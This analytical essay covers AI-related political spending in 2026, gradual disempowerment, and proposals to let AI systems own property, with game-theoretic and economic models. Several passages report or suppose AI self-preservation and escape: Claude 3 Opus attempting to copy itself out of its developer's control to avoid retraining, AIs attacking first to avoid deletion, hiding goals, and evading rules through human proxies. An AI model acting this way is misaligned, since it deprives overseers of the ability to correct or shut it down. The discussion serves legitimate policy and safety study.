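So far, the political influence connected with AI has come from people and companies. Two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates) spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic. However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred an affiliated nonprofit from using Anthropic's donation on elections.

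Estimates of total spending vary. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in official filings up to 6 November, including spending by other groups that wanted more regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First says it spent more than $63 million.

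The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman then cancelled a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's actions. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into super PACs.

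Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But it mostly chose safe seats, and according to Gage it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. She also warns that it is hard to tell what anyone's spending achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the general election.

The AI industry's political spending has led to little legislation so far. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that AI companies failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but supported state AI rules anyway. NDTV Profit notes, though, that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. This could help a company that already benefits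 from existing law or from having no law.

Silicon Valley companies and investors did better in races for California's state legislature, where they spent at least $50 million. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's* (2026) found that almost all the candidates they favoured won. In one district, outside groups spent $9.2 million in under two months to help a city councillor overtake a union leader who had been well ahead. Some of this money came from Airbnb and a cryptocurrency billionaire, so not all of it was about AI, and nobody knows yet how the winners will vote.

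The companies also lobby directly. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending a combined $5.8 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, a record quarter for each. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the subjects, including a bill named by Anthropic that would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. The bill would move wealth in the way Grossman and Helpman's model describes, but American disclosure rules don't require a company to reveal which side it took.

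Voters can organise when they notice what they stand to lose. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and local voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A small change in the rules for issuing shares would attract far less attention than a nearby data centre, even if it cost the same people more.

### Influence by AI systems themselves

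Humans gave all of this money for their own reasons, and if the spending works, the gains will go to human shareholders. No AI system is known to have lobbied for a law to benefit itself.

The nearest thing to a law written by AI agents is probably Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document guiding how its models behave. Kolt points out that its authors include several Claude models, which wrote first drafts of parts of the text. But Anthropic asked them to, and a company's internal guidelines aren't law. For public law, Kolt imagines an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that it can make online payments itself.

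Kolt also expects a few underlying models to do most of the legal work. The model that drafts a law might also advise the judge who interprets it, and a slight bias in that model would appear in thousands of documents. If a hundred rules a year each moved 0.02% of human wealth, the loss rate would be 2% a year. No single rule would look worth fighting, and this could happen without the model planning it.

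AI systems might also gain political influence through companies. Yampolskiy describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which a person sets up a company, puts software in charge of it and then withdraws, leaving a legal entity with no human members. He worries that such companies could give politicians unlimited amounts of money. American corporations can't donate to federal candidates, but the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision (2010) freed them to spend on their own political advertising. Donors can still do a lot within these rules, as the super PACs of 2026 show.

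### Whether states protect people they don't need

Lobbying can change laws only if lawmakers cooperate, and two works from 2025 argue that AI will make them more willing to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues) claims that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, so they have to keep both reasonably content. If machines do the work, governments lose this reason to keep people content, even if nobody plans a takeover. The changes can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that replace their workers have more money for lobbying, while the workers have less.

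Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing AI to oil. Rulers who can live off oil have less reason to educate their people or listen to them, and the same could be true of rulers who live off data centres. The argument resembles Olson's account of the stationary bandit, but it applies to elected governments too. It has some force in the United States, where income and payroll taxes on individuals brought in more than 80% of federal revenue in 2024, most of it from wages.

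Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. Most have stopped working, yet the US government paid them and other Social Security recipients about $1.5 trillion in 2024. One reason is that they vote. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted that year, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. But pensioners also have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and most workers hope to retire. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose those allies. Their payments are also less secure than they look. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that a man who had paid into Social Security for 19 years had no property right to his benefits, and that Congress could take them away.

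Resource-rich democracies give more direct evidence about the comparison with oil. Ross (2012) found in *The Oil Curse* that since about 1980 autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its government has saved about $2 trillion for a population of 5.6 million. This suggests that people who have votes and working courts before the new money arrives can keep their share of it. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

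Some aristocracies did lose their function. Japan's samurai had lived on hereditary payments from their lords in return for military service. The new central government took over these payments, which used up roughly a third of its budget. After it introduced conscription in 1873, it no longer needed the samurai to fight. In 1876 it forced them to exchange the payments for bonds that paid less, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them.

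British landowners did much better than the samurai. Parliament introduced a tax on inherited estates in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which it raised to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. Many families had to sell land, but *Who Owns England?* (Shrubsole, 2019) estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still hold about 30% of England. They had owned land directly, had seats in Parliament for most of this period and could use trusts to avoid much of the tax. The samurai had only a claim on the government's budget, and the government ended it within a few years of no longer needing them.

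These cases count against the strongest version of the argument, that states protect only the people they need. Groups without an economic role have kept a lot of wealth for generations when they had votes, useful allies or assets of their own. But those groups always lived among people whom the state still needed, so their history can't show what would happen if almost everyone lost their economic role at about the same time. The samurai case also shows a risk in relying on a government income to replace wages, since a legislature can cut a payment more easily than it can take a farm.

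### What a constitution can protect

Many constitutions require the state to compensate owners when it takes their property. Where such a rule applies, the gainers in the example above would have to pay the losers 120 to get 100, so they would drop the bill. David Lucas benefited from such a rule in 1992, when the US Supreme Court decided that a state normally has to pay if it removes all economic use of someone's land.

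Courts rarely treat a tax, or a zoning rule that halves the value of land, as a taking. They have also been lenient about inflation. Many American bonds used to promise repayment in gold or its value in dollars. Congress cancelled those promises in 1933, and the government then cut the dollar's value in gold by 41%. The Supreme Court held in 1935 that Congress had no right to break the promise on the government's own bonds, but that the bondholder who sued could recover nothing. A clever drafter would therefore avoid outright confiscation and look for a tax or monetary rule that had the same effect.

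Legislators can also change the constitution. India's Parliament ended the princes' guaranteed payments in 1971 and removed property from the list of fundamental rights in 1978. Amending the United States Constitution is much harder because three-quarters of the states have to agree. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have only about 4% of the population. This protects owners from sudden shifts in opinion, but it also makes a bad rule hard to remove once somebody has added it to the constitution.

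Delay may be a better defence against machine persuasion than it was against human lobbying. To amend its constitution, Sweden requires two identical votes in parliament with a general election in between. If most of the effect of a conversation disappears within ten months, a single campaign would often fail at the second vote. The persuader could pay for a second campaign, but opponents would have had time to prepare.

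A constitution protects property only if judges apply it and officials obey the judges. The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court but still could not count on officials to obey the ruling. If judges come to depend on AI systems to interpret the law, those systems will influence how much the constitution protects property.

### Votes for copies

Software with the right to vote might not need to persuade anyone, because it can copy itself. Yampolskiy expects that giving software civil rights would quickly make human votes irrelevant. A single program that doubled in number every day would outnumber 100 million human voters in 27 days. The copies could then tax human property as heavily as they liked without having broken any law.

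Lawmakers could give all copies of a model one vote between them, but its developer could then make a thousand slightly different versions and claim a vote for each. Voting rules in the City of London, the local government of Britain's main financial district, show how this might work. Businesses there can appoint voters from among their workers. A company with 500 workers gets 19 votes, but if it split into 50 companies with ten workers each, they would get two votes each, or 100 in total. Splitting up a company is expensive, which limits this tactic, but making another version of a model could cost very little.

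A fixed share of the vote for all machines together would remove the reason to make copies, but it could still give them a lot of power if they voted as a bloc. With 10% of the vote, united machines could pass any measure that just over 44% of human voters supported.

Letting only humans vote is the simplest rule and probably the safest for human owners. Its main drawback is that some AI systems may turn out to have interests that lawmakers ought to consider, and those systems could not vote to defend them. The rule also does nothing about other ways to influence the law, since AI systems could still draft bills and talk to the people who vote.

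## Whether AI systems should be allowed to own property

An AI system could own property without having a vote, as foreign companies already do. Some writers think humans would be safer if AI systems could own things, because an AI with assets would have something to lose by attacking humans or breaking the law. Others think this would give wealth to the agents that humans most need protection from.

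### What the law allows

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Only a legal person can own property, and AI systems aren't legal persons. Legislatures could change this, since they have made other non-human things legal persons. In 2017, New Zealand did so for the Whanganui River, with two people to act for it. The same year, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but the EU didn't adopt the idea.

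Several American states have ruled out AI ownership of property by denying AI systems legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and the environment, and Utah's covers plants and the weather, so AI wasn't the lawmakers' only concern. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth state and finds related bills in twelve states since 2022. However, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June.

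In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a bill to prohibit AI systems from gaining personhood status. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their software. Missouri senators heard testimony that month on a bill that would expressly bar AI systems from owning property. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the state's chamber of commerce objected that the bill's definitions were unclear. A Kentucky lawmaker plans a bill for the 2027 session, as Buczek (2026) reports in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

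Ohio's H.B. 469 would also bar AI systems from leading a business, as Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a clause that would attribute everything an AI system earns or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator could be three different companies, which might then dispute who owns the money. The Ohio Legislature's website still showed the bill in committee in March 2026.

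### Holding assets on an AI's behalf

People can already set assets aside for an AI system to use. In the simplest arrangement, someone keeps the money and lets the system decide how to spend it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, whose creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the account.

An AI system has more independence when it makes the decisions for a company, which can own a warehouse, sign contracts and sue. Humans normally still own the company, although Shawn Bayern has proposed a company with no members to avoid this.

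In a trust, a trustee owns the assets and must use them for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee steals them. An AI system can't sue, so it can't be an ordinary beneficiary. Many American states make an exception for pets by letting an owner leave money in trust for a pet's care and name a person to enforce the trust. A trust to keep a particular model running might work similarly, but it is unclear whether courts would uphold one.

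These arrangements can give an AI system effective control of property, but no legal right to it. If a trustee spent the money on a holiday, the system would depend on a human to object.

### Why humans and AI systems would attack each other

A law professor and a philosopher have made the most detailed case for letting AI systems own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI with different goals from humans, strong enough that it might win a fight but not certain to. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. To attack means to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so for humans it includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs are:

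| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

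Salib and Goldstein think present law creates incentives like these, though the numbers are invented. An AI company owns its models and everything they earn, so a model that spends computing power on its own goals costs the company money. The company will want to replace the model, and the police and courts will back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and to attack everyone who might help the company. Threatening to punish the AI would do little more to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

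In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) cites experiments in which Claude 3 Opus learned that Anthropic planned to train it in a way that conflicted with its values. In one setting, it tried to copy itself out of the company's control 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it knew nothing about the new training. Sekatskaya concludes that humans need a social contract with AI systems instead of coercion. But the model seems to have been protecting its values rather than its earnings, so a right to own property might not have changed what it did.

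### How trade changes the game

A right not to be deleted could prevent conflict between humans and an AI, but only if there is enough to divide between them. Suppose the right leads humans to treat an obedient AI somewhat better, so that it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both sides can do better only if the total is more than 4,000. If attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. Humans would also have a reason to break their promise later, because whatever the AI gains from the right comes out of their share.

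An exchange can make both sides better off. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. In Salib and Goldstein's example of an ordinary sale, buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 if they exchange goods for payment and 1 if they don't. Without a court, someone who takes the goods or the payment and gives nothing in return gets 5, so neither side can trust the other. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the contract.

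Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small contracts, which courts can enforce one at a time, to keep humans and AIs from attacking each other. A contract not to attack would not work, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. AIs also need property rights, or anyone could take the computing power they had earned. They also need to be able to sue for damage, or a human could threaten to delete them unless they worked for free. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because they think those rights would make humans less safe.

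In a repeated version of the game, the two sides can keep trading. Each side gains 3 per round, and either can end the game at any point by attacking. After 1,667 rounds, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from an attack.

### What the 1,667 rounds mean

The paper gives this result as 1,667 rounds (5,000 divided by 3, rounded up), though people sometimes quote it as 1,661. The model has an odd rule that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 whenever it attacks, so the attacker loses everything it had already earned from trade. The conclusion that humans no longer gain by confiscating what AIs own after 1,667 rounds depends on this rule. In reality, humans who had bought a thousand vaccines would still have them after they seized the AIs' computers.

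If both sides keep their earlier gains, only future rounds matter to the choice between trading and attacking. Humans who expect another 2,000 rounds, worth 6,000 in total, should keep trading, but those who expect only another 1,000 should attack, however long they have already been trading.

The rule also affects the three-round example in the paper's appendix, where trade yields 4 a round and a successful attack yields 10. A player who trades three times ends up with 12, but one who trades twice and then attacks would have 18 if they kept their gains, so both sides would expect an attack in the last round. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed end.

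They also ignore discounting, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. But sometimes no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per round, trading forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, by the same sum as for Thompson's taxing monopolist. This exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. How much patience that requires depends on how often the two sides trade.

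| One round of trade every | Yearly discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Day | 0.80 |
| Week | 0.97 |
| Month | 0.993 |
| Year | 0.9994 |

A fairly patient investor, with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, would keep the peace if trade yielded 3 a day but not if it yielded 3 a week. So peace requires the yearly gains from trade to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even very profitable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth $V$ in total to each side, and each thinks the other will trade with probability $q$. Trading is then worth $qV$, and attacking is worth $5{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q)$. Trading is better if

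$$q > \frac{1{,}000}{V - 4{,}000}$$

If $V$ is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate, but if $V$ is 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant AI systems rights before the systems become dangerous, partly because this would show that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can discourage violence between groups of people who need things from each other, but AI systems may not need anything from humans for long.

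### Whether AIs would still want human labour

At first, an AI would want to buy things that humans own, such as computers and land. Once it had bought them, humans would have little left to sell except their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if that work becomes worthless to AIs.

Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable even if AIs were better at everything, depending on what AIs were short of. An AI that is short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, so it can use its chips for something more valuable. People don't consume chips, so employing them uses little of what the AI lacks. An AI that is short of energy would see humans as competitors for it, and would do better to take the power stations. They suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but land would still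 be scarce.

Matthew Barnett's case for AI rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* depends less on human labour. He expects AI systems with their own goals to appear before any of them could take over the world, and argues that denying them all freedom would give them reason to hide those goals and try to escape. If a paperclip-maximising AI of roughly human ability could own property, it would do better to buy or make paperclips openly than to steal and risk deactivation. Barnett would grant rights while keeping control measures in place. His argument holds only while someone can still catch and punish the AI.

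The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that AIs will outcompete humans economically, so people will depend on their shares and on taxes from AI businesses. He wants AIs to have a stake in the existing system so they don't leave it. Humans start with the factories, power stations and computers, and an AI business would grow much faster by leasing them than by starting from scratch in a desert. He compares AIs to American workers, who put up with paying for pensioners but might rebel if the tax rate were 99%. However, humans lose some of the power that owning the factories gives them over AIs each time an AI business builds its own.

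Assadi doesn't rely on human labour either. He expects AIs with savings to protect property in general because they fear being robbed themselves.

| Proposal | What would discourage AIs from attacking | Does it need AIs to want human labour? |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | Losing future trade with humans | Yes, once AIs have bought what they want |
| Barnett | Legal ways to pursue their goals, and fear of punishment | No, but humans must be able to punish them |
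| Patel | The cost of leaving the human economy | No, but humans must own things AIs need |
| Assadi | Fear for their own property | No, but several AIs must fear being next |

I think Patel and Assadi make the safer assumption about labour, because people plan decades ahead for their property and nobody knows how long human work will be worth buying. But their two arguments don't protect humans permanently either. Under both, an AI has no reason to leave human property alone once it no longer needs human factories and does not fear other AIs.

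### Wages, alignment and growth

Assadi also argues that if AIs could keep their wages, companies would work harder to align them with human goals. Suppose an AI earns 100 a year. Today its owner takes all of it, but might spend 10 a year supervising an AI that would rather keep the money. An AI that wanted its owner to have the money would need no supervision, so aligning it is worth 10 a year. If the AI could keep its wages, the owner would get the 100 only if the AI chose to hand it over, so aligning it would be worth 100 a year.

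This gives the company a reason to make an AI loyal to the company, but a loyal AI isn't necessarily safe for everyone else. An AI that gave its wages to its developer might also help the developer steal. The incentive would be weaker if the law guaranteed developers part of their AIs' wages. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion piece by Salib and Goldstein, suggests such a share so that companies would still have a reason to build AIs. If the share were 30%, an unwilling AI that earned 100 would still pay its developer 30, so aligning it would be worth 70.

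AIs that could save their wages might also come to own nearly everything over time by being more patient than humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that faster growth could make up for this. Suppose AIs consume half of all output, but the economy grows by 5% a year instead of 3%. After about 36 years, the economy is twice the size it would otherwise have been, and from then on humans have more with half of it than they would have had with all of the smaller one. If AIs take 90%, humans have to wait about 120 years for this. Salib and Goldstein propose using taxes to deal with the remaining inequality, but AIs that own 90% of everything might be hard to tax.

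Some proponents of AI property rights expect them to speed up growth because free workers try harder and invent more. They cite a finding that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39–86%. But serfs had little reason to work hard when someone else kept what they produced, whereas developers may be able to train AIs to work hard without pay. If so, paying AIs would mean giving up part of the output for little extra growth.

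### Wealth that AIs could use against humans

An AI with money can hire hackers, fund politicians and buy weapons. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that giving AIs rights to stop them from scheming is like giving burglars money so they don't have to break in. Whatever the law forbids, some AIs will gain by doing it secretly. An AI that is allowed to own property but forbidden to start a pandemic will still start one if it expects to profit and get away with it.

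Barnett replied that people with very different aims mostly live together peacefully, and that most AIs would gain more by staying within a well-chosen line. This is partly right, because an AI with assets can lose them. But the reader described an AI that could double its wealth through a secret pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its starting wealth on average. The police would have to catch it more than half the time to make the plan unprofitable.

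Salib and Goldstein want to attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to report how they used their computing power, and they could not invest in weapons or political influence. The fine for a violation would depend on how much closer it brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if no harm had occurred yet. Companies already face similar rules but can sometimes avoid them by paying someone else to act for them, and an AI could likewise pay a human to make its political donations.

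Property rights would also make no difference to an AI that could already take whatever it wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say the same of an AI that humans can easily control, because it is not dangerous to begin with. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could switch off instantly. They think property rights matter for AIs between these two extremes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were harder to contain than GPT-4.

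Granting rights to these middling AIs could postpone a fight until humans are certain to lose it. Suppose humans would win 60% of the time if they fought now, but would always lose to an AI that had grown rich. If a fight is certain without rights, granting them makes humans safer as long as the chance of a later attack is below 40%. Salib and Goldstein treat a fight as practically certain. But if the chance of a fight without rights is only 25%, humans have a 10% chance of losing everything, and granting rights helps only if a later attack is less than 10% likely. So the case for rights depends heavily on how likely AIs are to attack if humans don't grant them.

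### Whether AIs could believe the promise

A legislature that lets AIs own property can also take that property away. If AIs expect this, they will treat their wealth as temporary, and having it will do little to discourage them from attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose future trade with AIs if they confiscated AI property. They point out that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

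Foreign companies are only a partly reassuring example, since Castro's government and Peru's generals both seized American ones. Voters face the same calculation as Olson's bandit. If they would get nothing more from AIs after a seizure, and their discount factor is 0.95, they are better off leaving AI wealth alone only while it brings them more than 5% of its value each year. Suppose AIs own £100 billion and humans gain £8 billion a year from trading with them and taxing them. The gain is 8%, so humans are better off leaving the wealth alone. If AI wealth rises to £400 billion and the yearly gain only to £12 billion, the gain is 3% and humans are better off confiscating it. They would be even more tempted if they could force the AIs to keep working afterwards.

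If humans expect AIs to become much stronger, they have a further reason to act against them while they still can. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this expectation would undermine a right not to be deleted, but think the gains from trade overcome the problem. That seems likely only if the gains are large and people expect them to last.

AIs would have other reasons to doubt human promises to respect their property. Lawmakers in twelve American states have tried to rule out AI personhood or related claims, and the courts did not stop Congress from breaking its treaties with Indian tribes. A constitutional amendment protecting AI property would be harder to reverse than a statute. AIs could also spread their assets across several countries, so that no single legislature could take everything. This would make human promises more believable, but it would also make it harder for a court to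 punish an AI that broke the law.

People could build trust by keeping smaller promises first. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, so keeping that promise is only weak evidence that humans would respect an AI's ownership of a valuable factory.

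### The case for not creating claimants

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against any form of legal personhood for AI systems. They think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even conscious ones would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood, especially when they work in swarms. They want natural persons to remain in control.

Their argument about consciousness doesn't rebut Salib and Goldstein, who want to change how AIs behave whether or not they have experiences. The point about swarms is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, because property law depends on identifying the owner. If a million copies of a model share an account and one of them steals, a court could fine all of them or perhaps none. If each copy has its own account, the thief can move its money to another copy before the police can act.

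The reader who criticised Barnett also objected that developers who could make an AI with no wish to steal could presumably make one with no wish to own property, so humans would not have to pay it to behave. If developers can't make such an AI, refusing to let an AI own property won't stop it from wanting things, but it will make them harder to acquire and keep.

Humans can also grant rights later, whereas taking them back might start the conflict the rights were meant to prevent. Salib and Goldstein consider the risk that early rights would be hard to reverse, but expect people to unite against AIs after a frightening attack. That would be too late if the attack succeeded. If only a few AIs took part, humans would have to decide whether to confiscate the property of all the others.

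A limited trust would be easier to reverse than personhood. A human trustee might hold a fixed sum that an AI could use as long as it obeyed the law, and a court could close the account. The AI would have something to lose, but not enough money to buy an army. However, the easier the account is to close, the less reason the AI has to count on keeping it.

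## How resources end up divided between humans and machines

If machines lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, how much humans would lose depends on whether the two groups need the same scarce things. Korinek's model of a shared economy is a good place to start because it treats humans and machines the same way.

### Sharing a fixed amount of land

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) models both humans and machines as supplying labour and absorbing output, whereas economists usually treat humans as consumers and machines as investment goods. People absorb food and housing, for example, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts. Korinek counted investment as absorption by machines and calculated that it made up 18% of US output in mid-2018, compared with 68% for human consumption. He thought the machines' true share was much higher, because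 companies record most of what they spend on machine absorption as ordinary expenses.

In the simplest version of the model, output $Y$ depends on an irreproducible factor $T$, such as land or energy, and on the numbers of humans $L_h$ and machines $L_m$:

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

$A_h$ and $A_m$ are the productivity of a human and of a machine, and $\alpha$ measures how much land matters. Each human needs an amount $s_h$ of output to survive and be replaced, and each machine needs $s_m$. The economy can sustain two populations indefinitely if their needs add up to what they produce:

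$$s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y$$

The largest combinations that satisfy this equation form a frontier. As an invented example, take 100 units of land, $\alpha = 1/2$, humans with a productivity of 1, and needs of 1 for each human and each machine. Without machines, the land supports 100 humans. If machines are exactly as productive as humans, every machine takes the place of one human. Machines allow the land to support more humans only if

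$$(1-\alpha)\frac{A_m}{s_m} > \frac{A_h}{s_h}$$

so in this example a machine has to be more than twice as productive as a human. Being slightly better isn't enough, because an extra worker on crowded land adds only half as much as the average worker produces. With machines that are four times as productive as humans, some points on the frontier are:

| Machines | Humans | Share of the land that humans own |
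|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 67 | 133 | 100% |
| 200 | 100 | 56% |
| 300 | 54 | 26% |
| 400 | 0 | 0% |

The first 67 machines help humans, but additional machines compete with them. With 67 machines, humans own all the land and the machines earn just enough to maintain themselves. Korinek notes that such machines could be called either human property or "emancipated but broke". The 133 humans earn only a quarter of what they need from wages, and land rent pays for the rest. If machines then acquire some of the land, they can support more machines, and the number of humans falls.

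The economy still works with 400 machines and no humans, because machines produce things for other machines. Korinek therefore rejects the common idea that businesses will always need human customers. He compares humans to horses, which lived in symbiosis with people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. Horses had no land of their own to live off when that happened.

### Why scarcity matters more than automation

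Machines that replace workers don't necessarily make workers poorer. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) shows that the long-run effect depends on whether the other things used in production can grow too. Suppose 100 workers and 100 units of capital produce 100 units of output, half of which goes to wages and half to the owners of capital. If machines then do the work of another 44 people, human wages fall from 50 to about 42 and the owners' income rises from 50 to 60. If the owners keep investing until capital has also grown by 44%, wages return to 50.

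Land is in fixed supply, so if workers and machines both need it, wages stay low and landowners keep the gains. Workers can lose even if more factories can always be built, because they need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a city where rich owners take the homes near the centre and workers have to commute from further out.

*The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes the large rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution to labour becoming the scarce input that limited production once machines and factories could accumulate. Workers lose that advantage if human-level intelligence can be reproduced too.

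Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to benefit from cheaper goods at first, while machines mostly consume resources that people hardly use, such as silicon. Later, as machines multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy. People might not starve, but they might have fewer children because they can't afford the space and education they want for them. Humans currently use only about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, so this stage could be a long way off for energy, but perhaps not for land near cities.

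Korinek's longer-run result is that human wages and numbers fall towards zero as machines improve, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- machines have no property rights, so all land rent goes to humans;
- machines don't want any of the scarce factors that go into human goods;
- machines can't do without something that only human labour can provide.

This result seems too pessimistic if humans can keep a fixed share of the land, since people with enough land could always grow their own food. It therefore seems to assume that humans sell or lose their land.

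### A century of spending and theft

Humans' share of wealth can fall because they spend more than machines or because machines take things from them. Suppose that humans start with 90% of all wealth, both groups earn 10% a year, and machines reinvest everything. If humans spend a fraction $c$ of their wealth each year, their share after $t$ years, with continuous compounding, is

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-ct}}{0.9\,e^{-ct} + 0.1}$$

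If they spend nothing but machines take a fraction $\ell$ of their wealth each year (the loss rate), their share is $0.9\,e^{-\ell t}$. After 100 years, the results are:

| What happens to human wealth each year | Humans' final share | Growth in human wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No spending or losses | 90% | 22,026-fold |
| Humans spend 3% | 31% | 1,097-fold |
| Machines take 2% | 12% | 2,981-fold |
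| Both | 1.3% | 148-fold |

Losing 2% to theft reduces the human share more than spending 3% does, because the machines keep what they take and earn a return on it. If humans spend 3% and lose 2%, ending all the theft would raise their final share from 1.3% to 31%. It would not bring the share back to 90%, because the rest of the decline comes from humans' own spending.

In the last case, humans are still 148 times as rich as at the start and can spend 148 times as much each year. That would be a very good outcome if prices stayed the same. But if the price of land rises by 6% a year, it increases about 403-fold over the century, and human wealth buys only 37% as much land as before. If the price keeps pace with total wealth, human wealth buys about 1.5% as much. People would have plenty of cheap manufactured goods and very expensive homes. Those who already owned their homes would be much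 safer than those who had held other assets.

The example assumes that both groups earn the same return, which favors humans if machines are better investors. The Darden School of Business reports an estimate by Korinek that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human side had almost stagnated. His definition of the machine side includes technology companies, whose shareholders are human, so the estimate doesn't show that humans were already falling behind.

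### How owners can lose control lawfully

Even if humans own most of the world's capital, their share could shrink without any theft or heavy spending. European aristocrats had a lot of land and political power when the Industrial Revolution began, but much of the new wealth went to people who built factories and railways. The aristocrats' experience of renting out farms did little to help them judge whether a steelworks was a good investment. Buying shares in the whole economy through an index fund solves only part of this problem, because these funds mostly hold companies that are already large, and much of the growth may come from new ones.

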